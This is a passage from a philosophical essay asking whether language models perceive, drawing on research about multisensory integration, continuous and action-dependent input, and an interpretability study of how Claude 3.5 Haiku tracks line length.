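The best estimate of where the sound came from is then a weighted average of two positions. The position estimated from both cues gets the weight P(one source | cues), and the position estimated from the sound alone gets the rest. If the cues are close together, the average is nearly the same as the estimate from both cues. If they are far apart, a single source is improbable, and sight has little effect on where the sound seems to come from.

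Körding and colleagues presented 19 students with a flash, a burst of noise, or both, at any of five positions spaced 5 degrees apart. The students pressed buttons to report where each had been. With four adjustable numbers, the model accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in 250 response frequencies. One of the four, p, the prior probability that the cues share a source, was only 0.28. The fitted values imply that a flash and a noise that both register straight ahead have about a 39 per cent probability of sharing a source, which falls to about 14 per cent if the noise registers 20 degrees to one side. A model that always combines the cues did much worse because it greatly overestimated the pull of distant flashes. A recent review, *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, reports the same gradual shift from combining cues to separating them, and that other primates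 also infer whether cues share a source.

The model also explains an odd result from an earlier experiment, in which people pointed to a sound and said whether it had the same source as a flash. When they said the sources were different, they tended to point too far from the flash. According to Körding and colleagues, this happened because people mostly reported two sources in trials where random error had already made the sound register too far from the flash, not because the flash changed where they heard it.

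These experiments were about location, but the same problem arises with speech. *Changing the Tendency to Integrate the Senses* gives the example of a video call in which two people talk at once, and the listener must match voices to faces before lip movements can help with the words. The McGurk effect occurs when the match is wrong. In *Multisensory Integration and Sense Modalism*, Mandrigin describes the classic version, in which a film shows lips forming "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", and viewers hear "da". The mouth forms a "d" further forward than a "g" and further back than a "b", so "da" is a kind of compromise. It is a reasonable one if a single mouth produced both cues, which is nearly always true when lips and voice are in sync.

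What people know about voices and faces can affect this matching. *Multisensory processing and perceptual consciousness* (Briscoe, 2017) discusses a study by Vatakis and Spence in which people judged whether a voice or the movement of a face had come first. They found this easier when a male voice went with a female face than when the two matched, presumably because people tend to perceive a matching voice and face as simultaneous. A later study found no such effect for the sight and sound of a piano key or of a hammer smashing ice, so speech may be a special case.

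In the McGurk film, combining sight and sound makes perception less accurate. A viewer correctly hears the soundtrack's "ba" with her eyes shut, but hears a syllable that nobody spoke when she opens them.

### What premise (1) could mean

"Perceiving requires integrating several sources of information" could stand for any of four claims:

- Without integration, there is no perception at all.
- Without integration, perception is less accurate.
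- Without integration, a creature has no experience of an objective world, that is, of things that exist whether or not it perceives them.
- Without integration, a creature does not perceive the way humans do.

The argument that language models do not perceive depends on the claim that perception requires combining several senses. The experiments support a weaker claim, that combining senses makes perception more accurate, at least in ordinary conditions where cues that seem to belong together usually do. The cook still perceives the height of the block when she uses sight alone, although the standard deviation of her judgements is 1 millimetre instead of 0.89.

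Research on integration also offers little support for the stronger claim, because the rule for combining senses starts with an estimate from each one. Ernst and Banks could calculate the weights only because their volunteers had already judged heights by sight alone and by touch alone. The first benefit Ernst describes, that one sense can take over from another, likewise assumes that one sense can work without the other.

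Some things are available to only one sense. Nobody has touched, heard or smelled a star, and only sight seems able to detect colour. If perception required several senses to agree on the same property, people could not perceive the colour of a tomato.

A defender might answer that the volunteers' eyes were not working alone. The volunteers had used sight and touch together all their lives, and perhaps sight can represent height in millimetres only because touch has calibrated it. Alais and Burr (2019) offer some support for this in a later handbook chapter, where they argue that the senses have to calibrate one another before combining them is useful. But this account still implies a period before calibration is complete in which the senses work without useful integration, and it would be strange to say that a child in that period doesn't see. Calibration may explain why her later estimates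 are good. Whether a single sense could ever have given her estimates of anything outside herself is a separate question, which philosophers have approached by imagining creatures with only one sense.

The weaker version of premise (1), which requires only several cues within one sense, is easier to defend. The brain estimates the shape of a surface by sight from its shading, the increasing density of its texture with distance, its shifts as the viewer moves, and the small differences between the two eyes' images. It may even combine these cues more thoroughly than it combines different senses. Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002), in *Combining Sensory Information*, showed people three objects, two of them identical, and asked which was the odd one out. If the brain keeps only the combined estimate, people should fail to notice an object whose cues differ from those of the others but average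 out the same. The experimenters found some such failures when both cues were visual, one from texture and one from the two eyes, but none when one cue came from sight and the other from touch. They concluded that fusion is mandatory within a sense but not between senses.

This makes the weaker version quite plausible. But if several cues within one sense are enough, the number of senses a system has no longer matters, and a single camera could supply all the sources that perception requires. Even this weaker requirement may be too strong. In an otherwise dark room, a person can see a single point of light and tell roughly what direction it is in, although she has almost no cues to its distance. Sight gets gradually poorer as cues are removed, and there is no obvious point at which it stops being perception.

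### The statue and the world of sounds

In *Traité des Sensations* (1754), the French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac asks the reader to imagine a statue that is organized inside like a human being but has never sensed anything. He gives it its senses one at a time, beginning with smell. When someone holds a rose under its nose, the statue is, as far as it can tell, the smell of a rose. It can remember earlier smells and distinguish up to three of them. If it has often smelled jonquil, rose and violet in that order, it comes to expect violet after rose. But it does not know that its sensations depend on anything outside it, and it cannot tell a vivid memory from a present smell or a dream from waking life.

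According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Étienne Bonnot de Condillac*, a second sense does little to help Condillac's imagined statue recognise anything outside itself. When the statue can smell and hear, it feels that it is both a smell and a sound, and so that it exists twice over. Sight gives it colours spread out in space, but it takes these for states of itself too.

Only touch teaches the statue that there are things outside itself. When it lays its hand on its chest, it feels something solid in both the hand and the chest. When it touches a table, it has this feeling only in the hand. Because the second sensation is missing, it concludes that there is something solid besides itself. Later, it moves objects about, notices that smells and sounds come and go with them, and learns that these belong to the objects.

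Condillac's statue supports premise (1) less than it first seems to. With smell alone, the statue is aware only of its own sensations, but adding hearing doesn't change that, and touch alone is enough to make it aware of external things. Touch does this because the statue can move its hand and compare the results. This is a reason to think that action matters to perception, which is one of the things people mean when they say that perception is continuous.

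Condillac was guessing, and his question was about what the statue would know. Burge has objected to this kind of approach in general because it makes perception depend on the perceiver's understanding of what it is for things to be outside it. A frog presumably has no idea that flies exist independently of frogs, yet it can see how big a fly is. In the same way, the statue might smell a rose without having any notion of roses. By Burge's own standard, it would still need a constancy, such as the ability to tell a weak smell nearby from a strong one further away, and it is hard to see how it could do that with a nose that never moves. If it couldn't, it would fail to perceive because it lacked a constancy, and adding hearing would not give it one for smells.

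In *Individuals* (1959), the English philosopher P. F. Strawson imagined a being that experiences only sounds. He assumed that sounds alone have no places, and thought that this creates a difficulty for the idea of an objective world. If a tune stops and then starts again, we can ask whether the same tune continued unheard or a new one just like it began. This question has an answer if there are places, because the tune can continue in the next room, but it seems to have none without them.

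Strawson's solution was to add a "master-sound", a continuous tone that slides up and down in pitch. As it slides, other sounds grow louder and then fade, much as stations do when someone turns a radio dial. The pitch of the master-sound can stand in for a place, so a tune that is always heard at one pitch can be said to continue there while the listener is at another. Philosophers have disagreed about whether a scale of pitches can substitute for space. If it can, the listener needed only more order within hearing, rather than a second sense.

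Real hearing already has some of that order, since people locate a click by comparing when it reaches each ear, as they did in Alais and Burr's experiment. This comparison again uses two cues within one sense.

It is hard to use animals to test whether perception needs several senses, because animals with only one are hard to find. Even the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells, responds to touch, chemicals and temperature. A closer case is the tick, which in Jakob von Uexküll's well-known description has three senses but never combines them. It waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, and then lets go. If it lands on something hairy, the touch sets it crawling, and when it reaches a warm, bare patch it bores in. Each sense triggers the next act, and no two of them contribute to a single estimate of anything. Biologists have since found that ticks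 can sense more than this. People who hesitate to say that the tick von Uexküll described perceives the mammal probably do so because a fixed response to a single chemical seems so crude, and it would seem just as crude if the tick had ten senses and used them all in this way.

Deafblind people show that perception doesn't need sight or hearing. Helen Keller lost both before she was two and went on to write books. Some deafblind people can follow speech by placing a hand on the speaker's face and feeling the lips, the jaw and the vibration of the throat. They perceive speech without hearing the sound or seeing the lip movements that conflict in the McGurk film. But they still have touch, smell and taste, and they feel warmth, balance and the position of their limbs, so their case can't show that a single sense would be enough. It also doesn't directly support the claim that a system with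 no bodily senses could perceive.

### Can one experience belong to two senses?

The claim that perception like ours requires combining the senses has the most support. How far it holds depends on whether human experience is itself multisensory or is only produced by multisensory brain processes.

Mandrigin examines what she calls sense modalism, the view that every conscious perceptual experience belongs to exactly one sense. People can still use several senses together. On this view, someone at a desk who sees a cup, smells the coffee and hears birds outside is having three experiences at once. The philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont disagrees. She holds that when the brain merges information about one property from two senses, the result is a single experience that belongs to both.

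Mandrigin shows that Ernst and Banks's experiment doesn't settle the matter in de Vignemont's favour. When the cook's combined estimate of the block's height is 54 millimetres, she might have one experience, partly visual and partly tactile, of a block that tall. Or she might have separate visual and tactile experiences of a block that tall, because each sense has adjusted to the other. Either way, she would choose the same block as the taller one in every trial.

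Mandrigin adds a third possibility, that the block still looks 55 millimetres tall and feels 50, and the cook settles on a height in between only when she judges. The odd-one-out experiment fits this fairly well, since people did not lose the separate estimates from sight and touch. Ernst replies that the brain sometimes fuses cues only partly, so that each estimate moves towards the other but remains distinct. As Mandrigin points out, this still leaves two experiences. But the volunteers in the original experiment never noticed a conflict, so they can hardly have settled it by reflection. Any compromise between the two estimates must have been quick and unconscious, so it is not obvious why it should count as judgement rather than perception.

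Casey O'Callaghan, whose work Briscoe surveys, has argued against the traditional view on broader grounds. He calls it the "composite snapshot" conception because it treats a person's total experience as the sum of a visual part, an auditory part and so on. One of his arguments compares good ventriloquism, in which the puppet seems to be speaking, with bad ventriloquism, in which the same kinds of sights and sounds do not seem to belong to one thing. O'Callaghan thinks the difference is that people watching the good performance experience the sights and sounds as features of a single event. Briscoe is not convinced, because a sceptic can say that the voice and the mouth simply seem closer together in place and time in the good performance, and Briscoe finds that the experiments O'Callaghan cites do not rule this out. One study even found that the effects of binding sights to sounds were just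 as strong when people experienced the two as separate events.

Briscoe is more impressed by cases in which two senses together reveal something that neither reveals alone. In a study by Huang and colleagues, musically trained people received some beats of a rhythm as sounds and the others as taps on the skin. Neither the sounds nor the taps had a recognizable metre on their own, but people recognized one when the two were combined. That metre can't have been part of a purely auditory experience or a purely tactile one. A defender of the traditional view can still say that the experience contains no new kind of quality, because metre is familiar from hearing alone.

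Flavour is harder to explain in that way. The flavour of mint depends on taste, on smells that reach the nose from the back of the mouth, on touch and temperature, and on a nerve that responds to chemical irritation. O'Callaghan favours the view that flavour is a kind of property no single sense can represent. If that is right, some human experience is multisensory by nature, and a creature with taste buds but no sense of smell could taste sweetness but never experience mint as people do.

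## Three meanings of continuous input

Premise (2) of the argument against language models is that perceiving requires a system to take in its surroundings continuously. "Continuous" can mean at least three things. A signal is dense if it is finely graded, so that a slightly brighter lamp produces a slightly stronger signal. It is ongoing if it keeps arriving. It is closed-loop if the system's actions change what it receives next, as when someone turns her head and gets a different view.

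An input can have some of these features without the others. A concert on headphones is dense and ongoing, but the music stays the same whichever way the listener turns. Two people playing chess by post are in a closed loop, because each move affects the reply, but the signals are a few symbols that arrive days apart. So a critic who shows that a language model lacks one kind of continuity still has to show that perception needs it.

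### Dense input and a child's first four years

The best-known argument about dense input comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years and then left to start a company of his own. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, an interview from March 2024, he compares the training text of a large language model with what reaches a small child's eyes. The text comes to about 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, and a person who read for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun puts the capacity of the optic nerve at roughly 20 megabytes per second. The child's total is then

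16,000 h × 3,600 s/h × 20,000,000 bytes/s = 1.15 × 10^15 bytes,

which is about 58 times the text, or 50 times if one rounds the total to 10^15 as LeCun does. He concludes that people get most of their knowledge from observing the world and interacting with it, and not from language.

The figure for the optic nerve is the weakest part of the calculation. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, gives a version in which each eye has a million nerve fibres, each carrying ten bytes per second. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a forum post that checks LeCun's arithmetic, cites a much lower estimate of 8.75 megabits per second for each eye, or about 2 megabytes per second for both. That would cut the child's total to about 1.2 × 10^14 bytes, only six times the text. LeCun has since put the text and the child's visual input at about 10^14 bytes each, which eliminates the factor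 of 50, in a July 2026 talk reported by Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

A deeper problem is that bytes are a poor measure of what someone can learn. At LeCun's original rate, a child who stares at a blank wall for a minute receives 1.2 gigabytes, nearly all of it the same as in the first second. In the interview, Fridman suggested that language is already compressed and holds more per byte than pictures do. According to Le's summary, LeCun accepts that video is redundant but thinks this is an advantage. In self-supervised learning, the method behind language models, a network learns by predicting one part of its input from another, which works only if the parts are related. This is a good answer as far as learning goes, but it means that neither the raw byte count nor a compressed one measures how much the child has learned about the world.

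More importantly for premise (2), the comparison concerns training, which bears on a model's stored knowledge, whereas perception depends on what a system is receiving now. The psychologist Alan Slater and colleagues reported in 1990 that babies about two days old respond to the real size of a cube when its distance varies. If that is right, these babies have a constancy, as Burge requires of a perceiver, after a few hours of looking.

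The present signal also does not have to be very dense. In *Subretinal electronic chips allow blind patients to read letters*, a study of retinal implants, surgeons placed a light-sensitive chip with about 1,500 elements under the retinas of blind people. That is far fewer than the million fibres in an optic nerve, yet one patient could read large letters and combine them into words. The view was crude, but it would be odd to say that the patient did not see the letters.

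A text-only model lacks dense input, since its vocabulary has nothing between "warm" and "hot" except other words. When a model takes images, an encoder turns small differences in brightness and colour into small differences in the numbers that the network receives. In 2024 LeCun dismissed such visual additions to language models as "hacks", because developers had not trained those systems on video. He was objecting to how well the models understood their input, and no longer to how finely that input could vary.

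### Ongoing input in people

Human sight is less continuous than it seems. People's eyes jump about three times a second, and the visual system suppresses most of the blur during each jump. A cook therefore sees the details of a kitchen in a series of glimpses, but notices no gaps between them.

Some researchers think that perception also advances in steps. *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* describes one of their examples, the colour phi illusion. A screen shows a disc of one colour, then a disc of another colour in a different place. People see a single disc that moves across and changes colour on the way. Nothing about the first disc reveals where the second will be or what colour it will have, so the brain can fill in the movement and the colour change only after the second disc has appeared. If people perceive nothing until then, it is no longer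 puzzling that the colour seems to change before the second disc appears.

Another example is the flash-lag effect, in which a moving object appears ahead of a flash that is actually level with it. *The Flash-Lag, Fröhlich and Related Motion Illusions* explains this by dividing vision into moments of 100 to 150 milliseconds and supposing that a moving object registers only in its last position within each moment. Suppose the moment lasts 120 milliseconds and the flash comes halfway through. A disc moving at 10 degrees per second then travels another 0.6 degrees before the moment ends, so it appears 0.6 degrees ahead of the flash. With only one adjustable number, the length of a moment, the theory fits measurements of several such illusions.

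Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, looked for the boundaries between these moments. They showed people a line whose lower half was shifted slightly to one side, followed by straight lines further and further out on both sides, so that two streams of lines seemed to move apart. People saw the shift in the later lines too, although these were straight. When the experimenters also shifted a later line, people blended the two shifts and could not report either separately. Depending on the person, this blending continued for up to 450 milliseconds. Two shifts on either side of a boundary did not blend, even if they were close together in time and space. A smoothly moving average would not produce such a boundary.

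In *Time Slices*, Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) propose that perception happens in two stages. First, the brain analyses colours, shapes and movements almost continuously and without awareness. When it finishes, the results all become conscious at once. Even an event's duration is a kind of label, so a person can experience a flash as very brief without having a very brief experience. In *All in Good Time*, Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig (2020) defend the same model with evidence that later events can change how people perceive earlier ones, even when the interval between them is surprisingly long. According to a review in *Inference* (2022), as much as half a second may pass before a person perceives an event.

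Not everyone accepts this. Fekete and colleagues suggested that a window that slides smoothly through time could explain the same results. Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019) replied in *Building perception block by block* that simple sliding windows cannot account for apparent motion. When VanRullen and Koch reviewed the evidence in 2003, they were surprised that such a basic question was still unsettled. *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* quotes them and White, who more recently doubted whether any evidence could show that perception comes in frames.

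Even if Herzog and colleagues are right, a defender of premise (2) can point out that in their model only the conscious percepts are discrete, while the unconscious processing that leads up to them is nearly continuous. Discrete perception would therefore show that a system can perceive when its percepts are discrete, but not that it can perceive when its input is discrete.

Very brief glimpses are better evidence on that point. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues showed people photographs they had never seen, for 20 milliseconds each, and asked whether there was an animal in the picture. People were right about 94 per cent of the time. Their brains went on working after the picture had gone, but seeing an animal evidently does not require input that keeps arriving.

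People stop seeing an image that stays still on the retina, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. Normally, the eyes drift and tremble even when someone stares at a single point, and *Seeing via Miniature Eye Movements* notes that they also make tiny jumps a few times a second. Experimenters can cancel the effect of these movements by tracking the eye and shifting the display to match. The image then fades over several seconds and may vanish, according to *Neuronal control of fixation and fixational eye movements*. If the cancellation is complete, the image never comes back, though *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in* reports that a sudden noise can restore it in less perfect conditions. Images from retinal implants that stimulate a fixed spot also fade. What patients saw faded after about 15 seconds with one pulse every three seconds, and after half a second with ten pulses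 per second. Patients with the light-sensitive chip saw a steady image, because the chip moves with the eye and so samples a slightly different part of the scene each time.

But light keeps reaching the eye while the image fades, and the implant keeps sending pulses. So ongoing input isn't enough to sustain vision. The input also has to change, and the eye produces much of that change by moving. However, *Finely tuned eye movements enhance visual acuity* reports no fading with small, sharp, high-contrast targets in the centre of the view. People also see the image before it fades, so the experiments show more about what sustains vision than about what it takes to see something at all.

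### Models that work in turns and models that keep listening

A chatbot that answers typed messages has no ongoing input. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that one can stop such a system after any token, use the computers for something else and resume a week later without changing the next token. A cook can't pause her brain like this, and if she could, the pan on her stove would boil over in the meantime.

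It is tempting to infer that such a model is confined to the present token. William James imagined a mind of this kind and compared it to the spark of a glow-worm, which lights up the point it covers and leaves the rest in darkness. Shanahan rejects the inference. Each new token depends on the whole conversation in the context, so the recent past still has an effect, and the network's task is to predict what comes next. He does see another difference between the two cases. What an animal sees at one moment usually resembles what it saw just before, and change stands out against that stability. Neighbouring tokens of text have no such resemblance. (Neighbouring frames of a video do, and Shanahan excludes models with multimodal input from his discussion.)

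Many voice assistants also work in turns. They wait for a pause, treat everything before it as a message, and then answer. Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, instead divides time into frames of 80 milliseconds. In each frame it takes in a piece of the user's speech while producing a piece of its own, so it can process an interruption while it talks. When nobody is speaking, it receives and produces silence, but its network still runs about twelve times a second. Nvidia's PersonaPlex (2026) builds on Moshi and lets developers choose the voice and the role.

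Moshi's frames are shorter than the 100 to 150 milliseconds that the discrete theory assigns to a moment of human vision. The two aren't equivalent, since a frame is a unit of input and a moment is supposed to be a unit of perception. But someone who thinks people see in steps has little reason to object that Moshi hears that way.

Live video is harder because there is so much of it. VideoLLM-online, a 2024 research system, decides after every frame whether to speak, so a user can ask it to say when the water boils. In 2025, Google's interface for live conversations with Gemini took in sound as a stream but sampled the camera only about once per second. If toast popped up between two samples, the model could receive the sound of the click and images of the toast before and after, but no image of it in the air.

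No such system can keep everything. StreamingVLM, a 2025 model for videos that run for hours, keeps a short stretch of recent video and a longer stretch of recent text, including its own commentary. This partly answers Sminchisescu's question about the pan in the oven. Once the footage has dropped out of the context, the model can report where the pan is only if it wrote something like "she puts the pan in the oven" at the time. A person who watched the same scene might remember the pan without having put it into words.

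*Continuous Perception Benchmark* (Wang, Weng and Yeung-Levy, 2024) tests for this kind of weakness. A virtual camera moves along a fixed path through a simulated room with chairs and tables, and objects are scattered on the tables. From the video, a model has to count all the objects of one kind, such as mugs. A model that processes only a few widely spaced frames may miss a whole table. A model that cuts the video into chunks, counts the mugs in each and adds up the counts will count a mug twice if it is in view at the end of one chunk and the start of the next. To count correctly, a model has to process nearly the whole video and recognize mugs it has already counted.

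All the commercial and open-source models in the test struggled. Wang and colleagues conclude that none of them could understand visual input holistically, but the result doesn't support so broad a claim, because models of that generation often miscounted things in single pictures too. The task also does not strictly require a continuous stream, since a patient person could find the answer from overlapping photographs. The result does show that these models, as of 2024, could receive a whole video and still fail to keep track of what was in it, which would make ongoing input of little use to them.

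### Whether a model can tell that time has passed

Suppose the cook types "I've put the eggs on" and, twelve minutes later, "Are they done?" In a text-only model's context, these messages are adjacent. Unless the software adds the time to each message, the model cannot distinguish a gap of twelve minutes from one of twelve seconds. This follows from Shanahan's point about pauses.

Models can roughly judge how much time has passed from the amount of text, because a long conversation usually takes longer than a short one. Minghan Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*. They asked language models to judge how long dialogues had lasted, told them in other tasks that the user was in a hurry, and put them in a navigation game with a bomb about to go off. They found that models had some awareness of passing time and could adapt to it, for example by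 giving shorter answers, but this varied with model size and reasoning ability.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, also from 2025, is less encouraging. It tests agents that have looked something up, such as the weather or a share price, and then receive a related question after a delay. The agent has to decide whether to rely on the old result or look again, and the paper compares these decisions with people's preferences. Without information about the time, most models did little better than chance. Timestamps helped only a little, and even the best models agreed with people in only about 65 per cent of cases. So these models often failed to use the time even when they were given it. Better training may fix that, and these results are more than a year old.

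A clock in the context is a signal about time that the model can misread, so reading it meets the working definition of perception in a weak sense. A model like Moshi has something closer to a sense of duration. It receives a new frame every 80 milliseconds, so a minute of silence is 750 frames, and such a model could learn to respond differently to short and long silences without being told the time.

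### Input that depends on action

The most demanding meaning of "continuous" ties perception to action. In *A Sensorimotor Account of Vision and Visual Consciousness* (2001), the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë argue that seeing is something people do. When the cook walks towards the kettle, its image on her retina expands. When she turns her eyes to the left, the image moves to the right, and when she shuts them, it disappears. The whistle gets louder as she approaches and shifts between her ears as she turns her head, but shutting her eyes has no effect on it. O'Regan and Noë call these regularities sensorimotor contingencies. On their account, seeing means exploring the surroundings with a practical mastery of the regularities typical of vision. They also attribute the difference between seeing and hearing to these regularities, rather than to a special quality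 that the brain adds.

O'Regan and Noë discuss a missile guidance system that meets part of this condition. It steers to keep an aircraft in its camera's view, adjusting to the way the image grows when the missile speeds up and shifts when it turns. They accept that the system has mastered the rules of tracking aircraft, but deny that it is visually aware, because awareness also requires a perceiver to use this mastery in thinking and planning. So their theory does not require a biological body for awareness, but a closed loop alone is not enough.

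In the classic experiment on action and sight, Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised pairs of kittens in darkness except for about three hours a day, which each pair spent in a small round room with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness. The other sat in a basket hung from the opposite end of the same bar, so it moved whenever the first kitten did. It got much the same visual input, but its own leg movements had no effect on what it saw. The walking kittens soon put out their paws when the experimenters lowered them towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects and avoided a glass sheet over what looked like a deep drop. The kittens in the baskets did none of this reliably.

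Held and Hein had kept the stream of images nearly equal, so the passive kittens lacked the connection between their own movement and what they saw. This supports the case for a closed loop, but it concerns how vision develops and guides the body. The passive kittens were not blind, since their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects. After two days of running freely in a lit room, they passed the tests they had failed. They may have seen the drop without knowing what to do with their paws.

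LeCun uses human infants on both sides of this question. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes eight-month-olds in high chairs who throw one toy after another on the floor and watch it fall, which he regards as an experiment on gravity. But in the 2024 interview he stresses that babies in their first few months have hardly any influence on the world and still learn an enormous amount by watching. His example of a science without experiments is astronomy, since nobody can move a planet to see what happens. Astronomers do point their telescopes, though, and O'Regan and Noë's account requires only that the observer can move the sensor, even if the object is out of reach.

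Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about AI in *Generating Meaning*. They work with active inference, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and reduces its errors by changing its expectations or by acting to change the input. For example, a person who isn't sure whether the dark shape in the hall is a coat or a visitor can switch on the light. Pezzulo and colleagues call current generative AI passive because it learns from data that others have collected. A living creature has to predict and control the results of its own actions to stay alive, so it keeps testing its model of the world. They think genuine understanding depends on this.

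Shanahan makes a similar contrast. He writes that language models are disembodied because "they do not interact in continuous time with a persistent, spatially extended world". By this standard, the world has to last and be laid out in space, and the system has to act in it through a body, at the world's own pace. A chatbot that receives only typed messages meets none of these requirements. Shanahan specifies that he means the dialogue agents of early 2024, without images, tools or memory between conversations.

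### Perceivers who cannot move and agents that can act

Perception does not require action at the time, because people can still perceive while paralysed. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues inject him with a large dose of curare, a drug that paralyses the muscles. He could not move or breathe on his own, and a machine kept him alive. Afterwards he said he had been fully conscious throughout, and he could report what people around him had said and done.

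A defender of the sensorimotor account can reply that Smith had moved about for decades before the experiment and kept his mastery of the rules while he was paralysed. That seems right, and it preserves the theory as an account of what a perceiver has to know. But the defender must then give up the claim that the input has to be part of a closed loop during perception, and claim only that perceivers must have acted at some time. Even this weaker claim is hard to reconcile with Slater's two-day-old babies, who had done very little, though they could move their eyes and heads.

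A closed loop is not enough for perception either. When a thermostat turns on the heating, the room warms up and the thermostat's next reading is higher. This loop adds nothing to what the reading represents, so by Burge's standard the thermostat is no more a perceiver than the digital thermometer.

Language models can be in such a loop too when they run as software agents. When an agent scrolls down a web page, the text in its next screenshot has moved up. If it clicks a button expecting a form and gets an error message, it learns that it was wrong about the button. A programming agent that suspects a fault in one line can change the line and run the program again, which is much like switching on the light in the hall. Developers now also train models in such loops by rewarding actions that succeed, so not all of a model's learning is passive in Pezzulo and colleagues' sense. Agents still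 have no body to keep alive. That may affect whether anything is at stake for them, but it is not obvious why they would need a body to register an error message correctly.

Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, hesitates to say that a simple chatbot has beliefs because it cannot check its words against the world and correct them. He adds that tools gradually close this gap. An agent can send a real email, and it can discover its mistakes by consulting an outside source.

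Most software agents still don't have to keep pace with their surroundings. A web page usually looks the same whether an agent takes one second or thirty to choose its next click, so Shanahan's pauses do no harm. An agent that watched a pan of milk through a camera and controlled the hob would have to act in time. If it needed ten seconds to process each image and the milk boiled over in five, it would see the milk rising too late to stop it, as a slow or distracted cook would.

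## Whether text can be a sense

If a text-only model perceives anything, it does so through text. When a cook types that the kettle is whistling, whether the model perceives the message is a separate question from whether it perceives the kettle through the message. People, too, can perceive a message without perceiving what it describes, as when someone reading a letter about a wedding sees the ink but not the wedding.

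A person perceives a written message easily, but it is not obvious that a language model perceives it at all, since the model receives a row of token numbers and never the shapes of the letters.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model that learns to predict such text has to predict where the lines end. A person can see how much room is left on a line, but a language model's input doesn't include the number of characters in each token or the position of the margin. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks without being given this information.

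One of their prompts is a passage about engineers choosing a metal, with an unstated limit of 50 characters per line. The first two lines have 49 and 47 characters. The third line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should produce a line break first. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. To get both cases right, the model needs the number of characters so far in the line, the line width, the space remaining and the length of a word it has not yet written.

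The network computes the count in its first two layers. The vector for each token already contains information about the token's length. Several attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) use the last line break and the tokens since then. At about four characters per token, a token ten places after a line break is probably about 40 characters into the line. The heads then adjust this estimate up if the recent tokens are long and down if they are short. The combined output of five heads in the first layer accounts for 93 per cent of the variation in the true count, and the combined output of eleven heads in the first two layers accounts for 97 per cent. When Gurnee and colleagues measured the count with probes (simple statistical models trained to recover a quantity from a network's activity), the typical error was about five characters.

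The network represents the count as a position along a curve, rather than as a single number that grows. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the network's activity for every count from 1 to 150, which gave 150 points in a space with many dimensions. Six of those dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among the points, and within them the points lay in order along a twisting curve, somewhat like a coiled spring. On a straight line, the points for 41 and 42 would nearly coincide unless the line were very long, and a separate dimension for each count would require 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts close together but distinguishable.

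Gurnee and colleagues also found ten components of the network's activity that each respond to a range of counts. Two were active at the word "called", one for counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the counts get higher, which also happens when people and animals judge numbers. They compare these components to place cells, the nerve cells that fire when a mouse is in a particular spot.

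A similar curve at each line break represents the width of the line that has just ended. Other heads compare the two curves by, in effect, rotating the curve of counts until, for example, a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50. Such a head responds most strongly about five characters before the limit. One of these heads gives much the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17, but several heads with different offsets can together tell these cases apart. Late in the network, the space remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

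A network could contain all this without using it, so Gurnee and colleagues altered the model's activity to test whether it did. When they removed the dimensions that carry the count, the model's predictions became much worse where a line break came next, but hardly changed elsewhere. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they also subtracted the average activity for a count of 42 and added the average for another count. Doing this in only six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

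Finally, Gurnee and colleagues looked for an illusion. Some of the heads that normally connect one line break to the previous one also respond to the characters "@@", which serve as a separator in files that list changes to a program, so a count might sensibly start there. When they put "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads responded to it and the model no longer predicted the line break, which it had previously given a probability of 0.79. They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most lowered the probability only moderately. The few that disrupted the prediction were mostly pairs common in code, such as ">>" and "}}", and the more a pair diverted the heads, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction. The illusion also occurred when the prompt directly asked which of two pieces of text was shorter.

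In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks to people. Gurnee and colleagues write that they are "not claiming any direct analogy" with such illusions, though they find the parallels suggestive. They tentatively suggest that the model misapplies something it has learned about "@@", much as people's experience of perspective can mislead them about the size of things in a drawing.

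### The same task in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers turned to models anyone can download. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested such models on 1,000 web documents wrapped into lines of 150 characters. The Gemma-2 models predicted 71 to 78 per cent of the line breaks correctly, while the much older GPT-2 models predicted only 12 to 20 per cent. Size doesn't explain the gap, because the small Pythia-410m reached 64 per cent and the largest GPT-2, several times bigger, reached only 20. T-Tech's researchers suspect the difference comes from how much wrapped text each model was trained on. If so, a model's sensitivity to line width depends on its history, as an animal's senses do.

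The stronger models had a spiral similar to Claude's, but three dimensions usually captured about 95 per cent of the variation, compared with six for Claude. The count was easiest to read out between the third and the eighteenth layer, depending on the model. These results are correlational, since T-Tech did not alter the representations.

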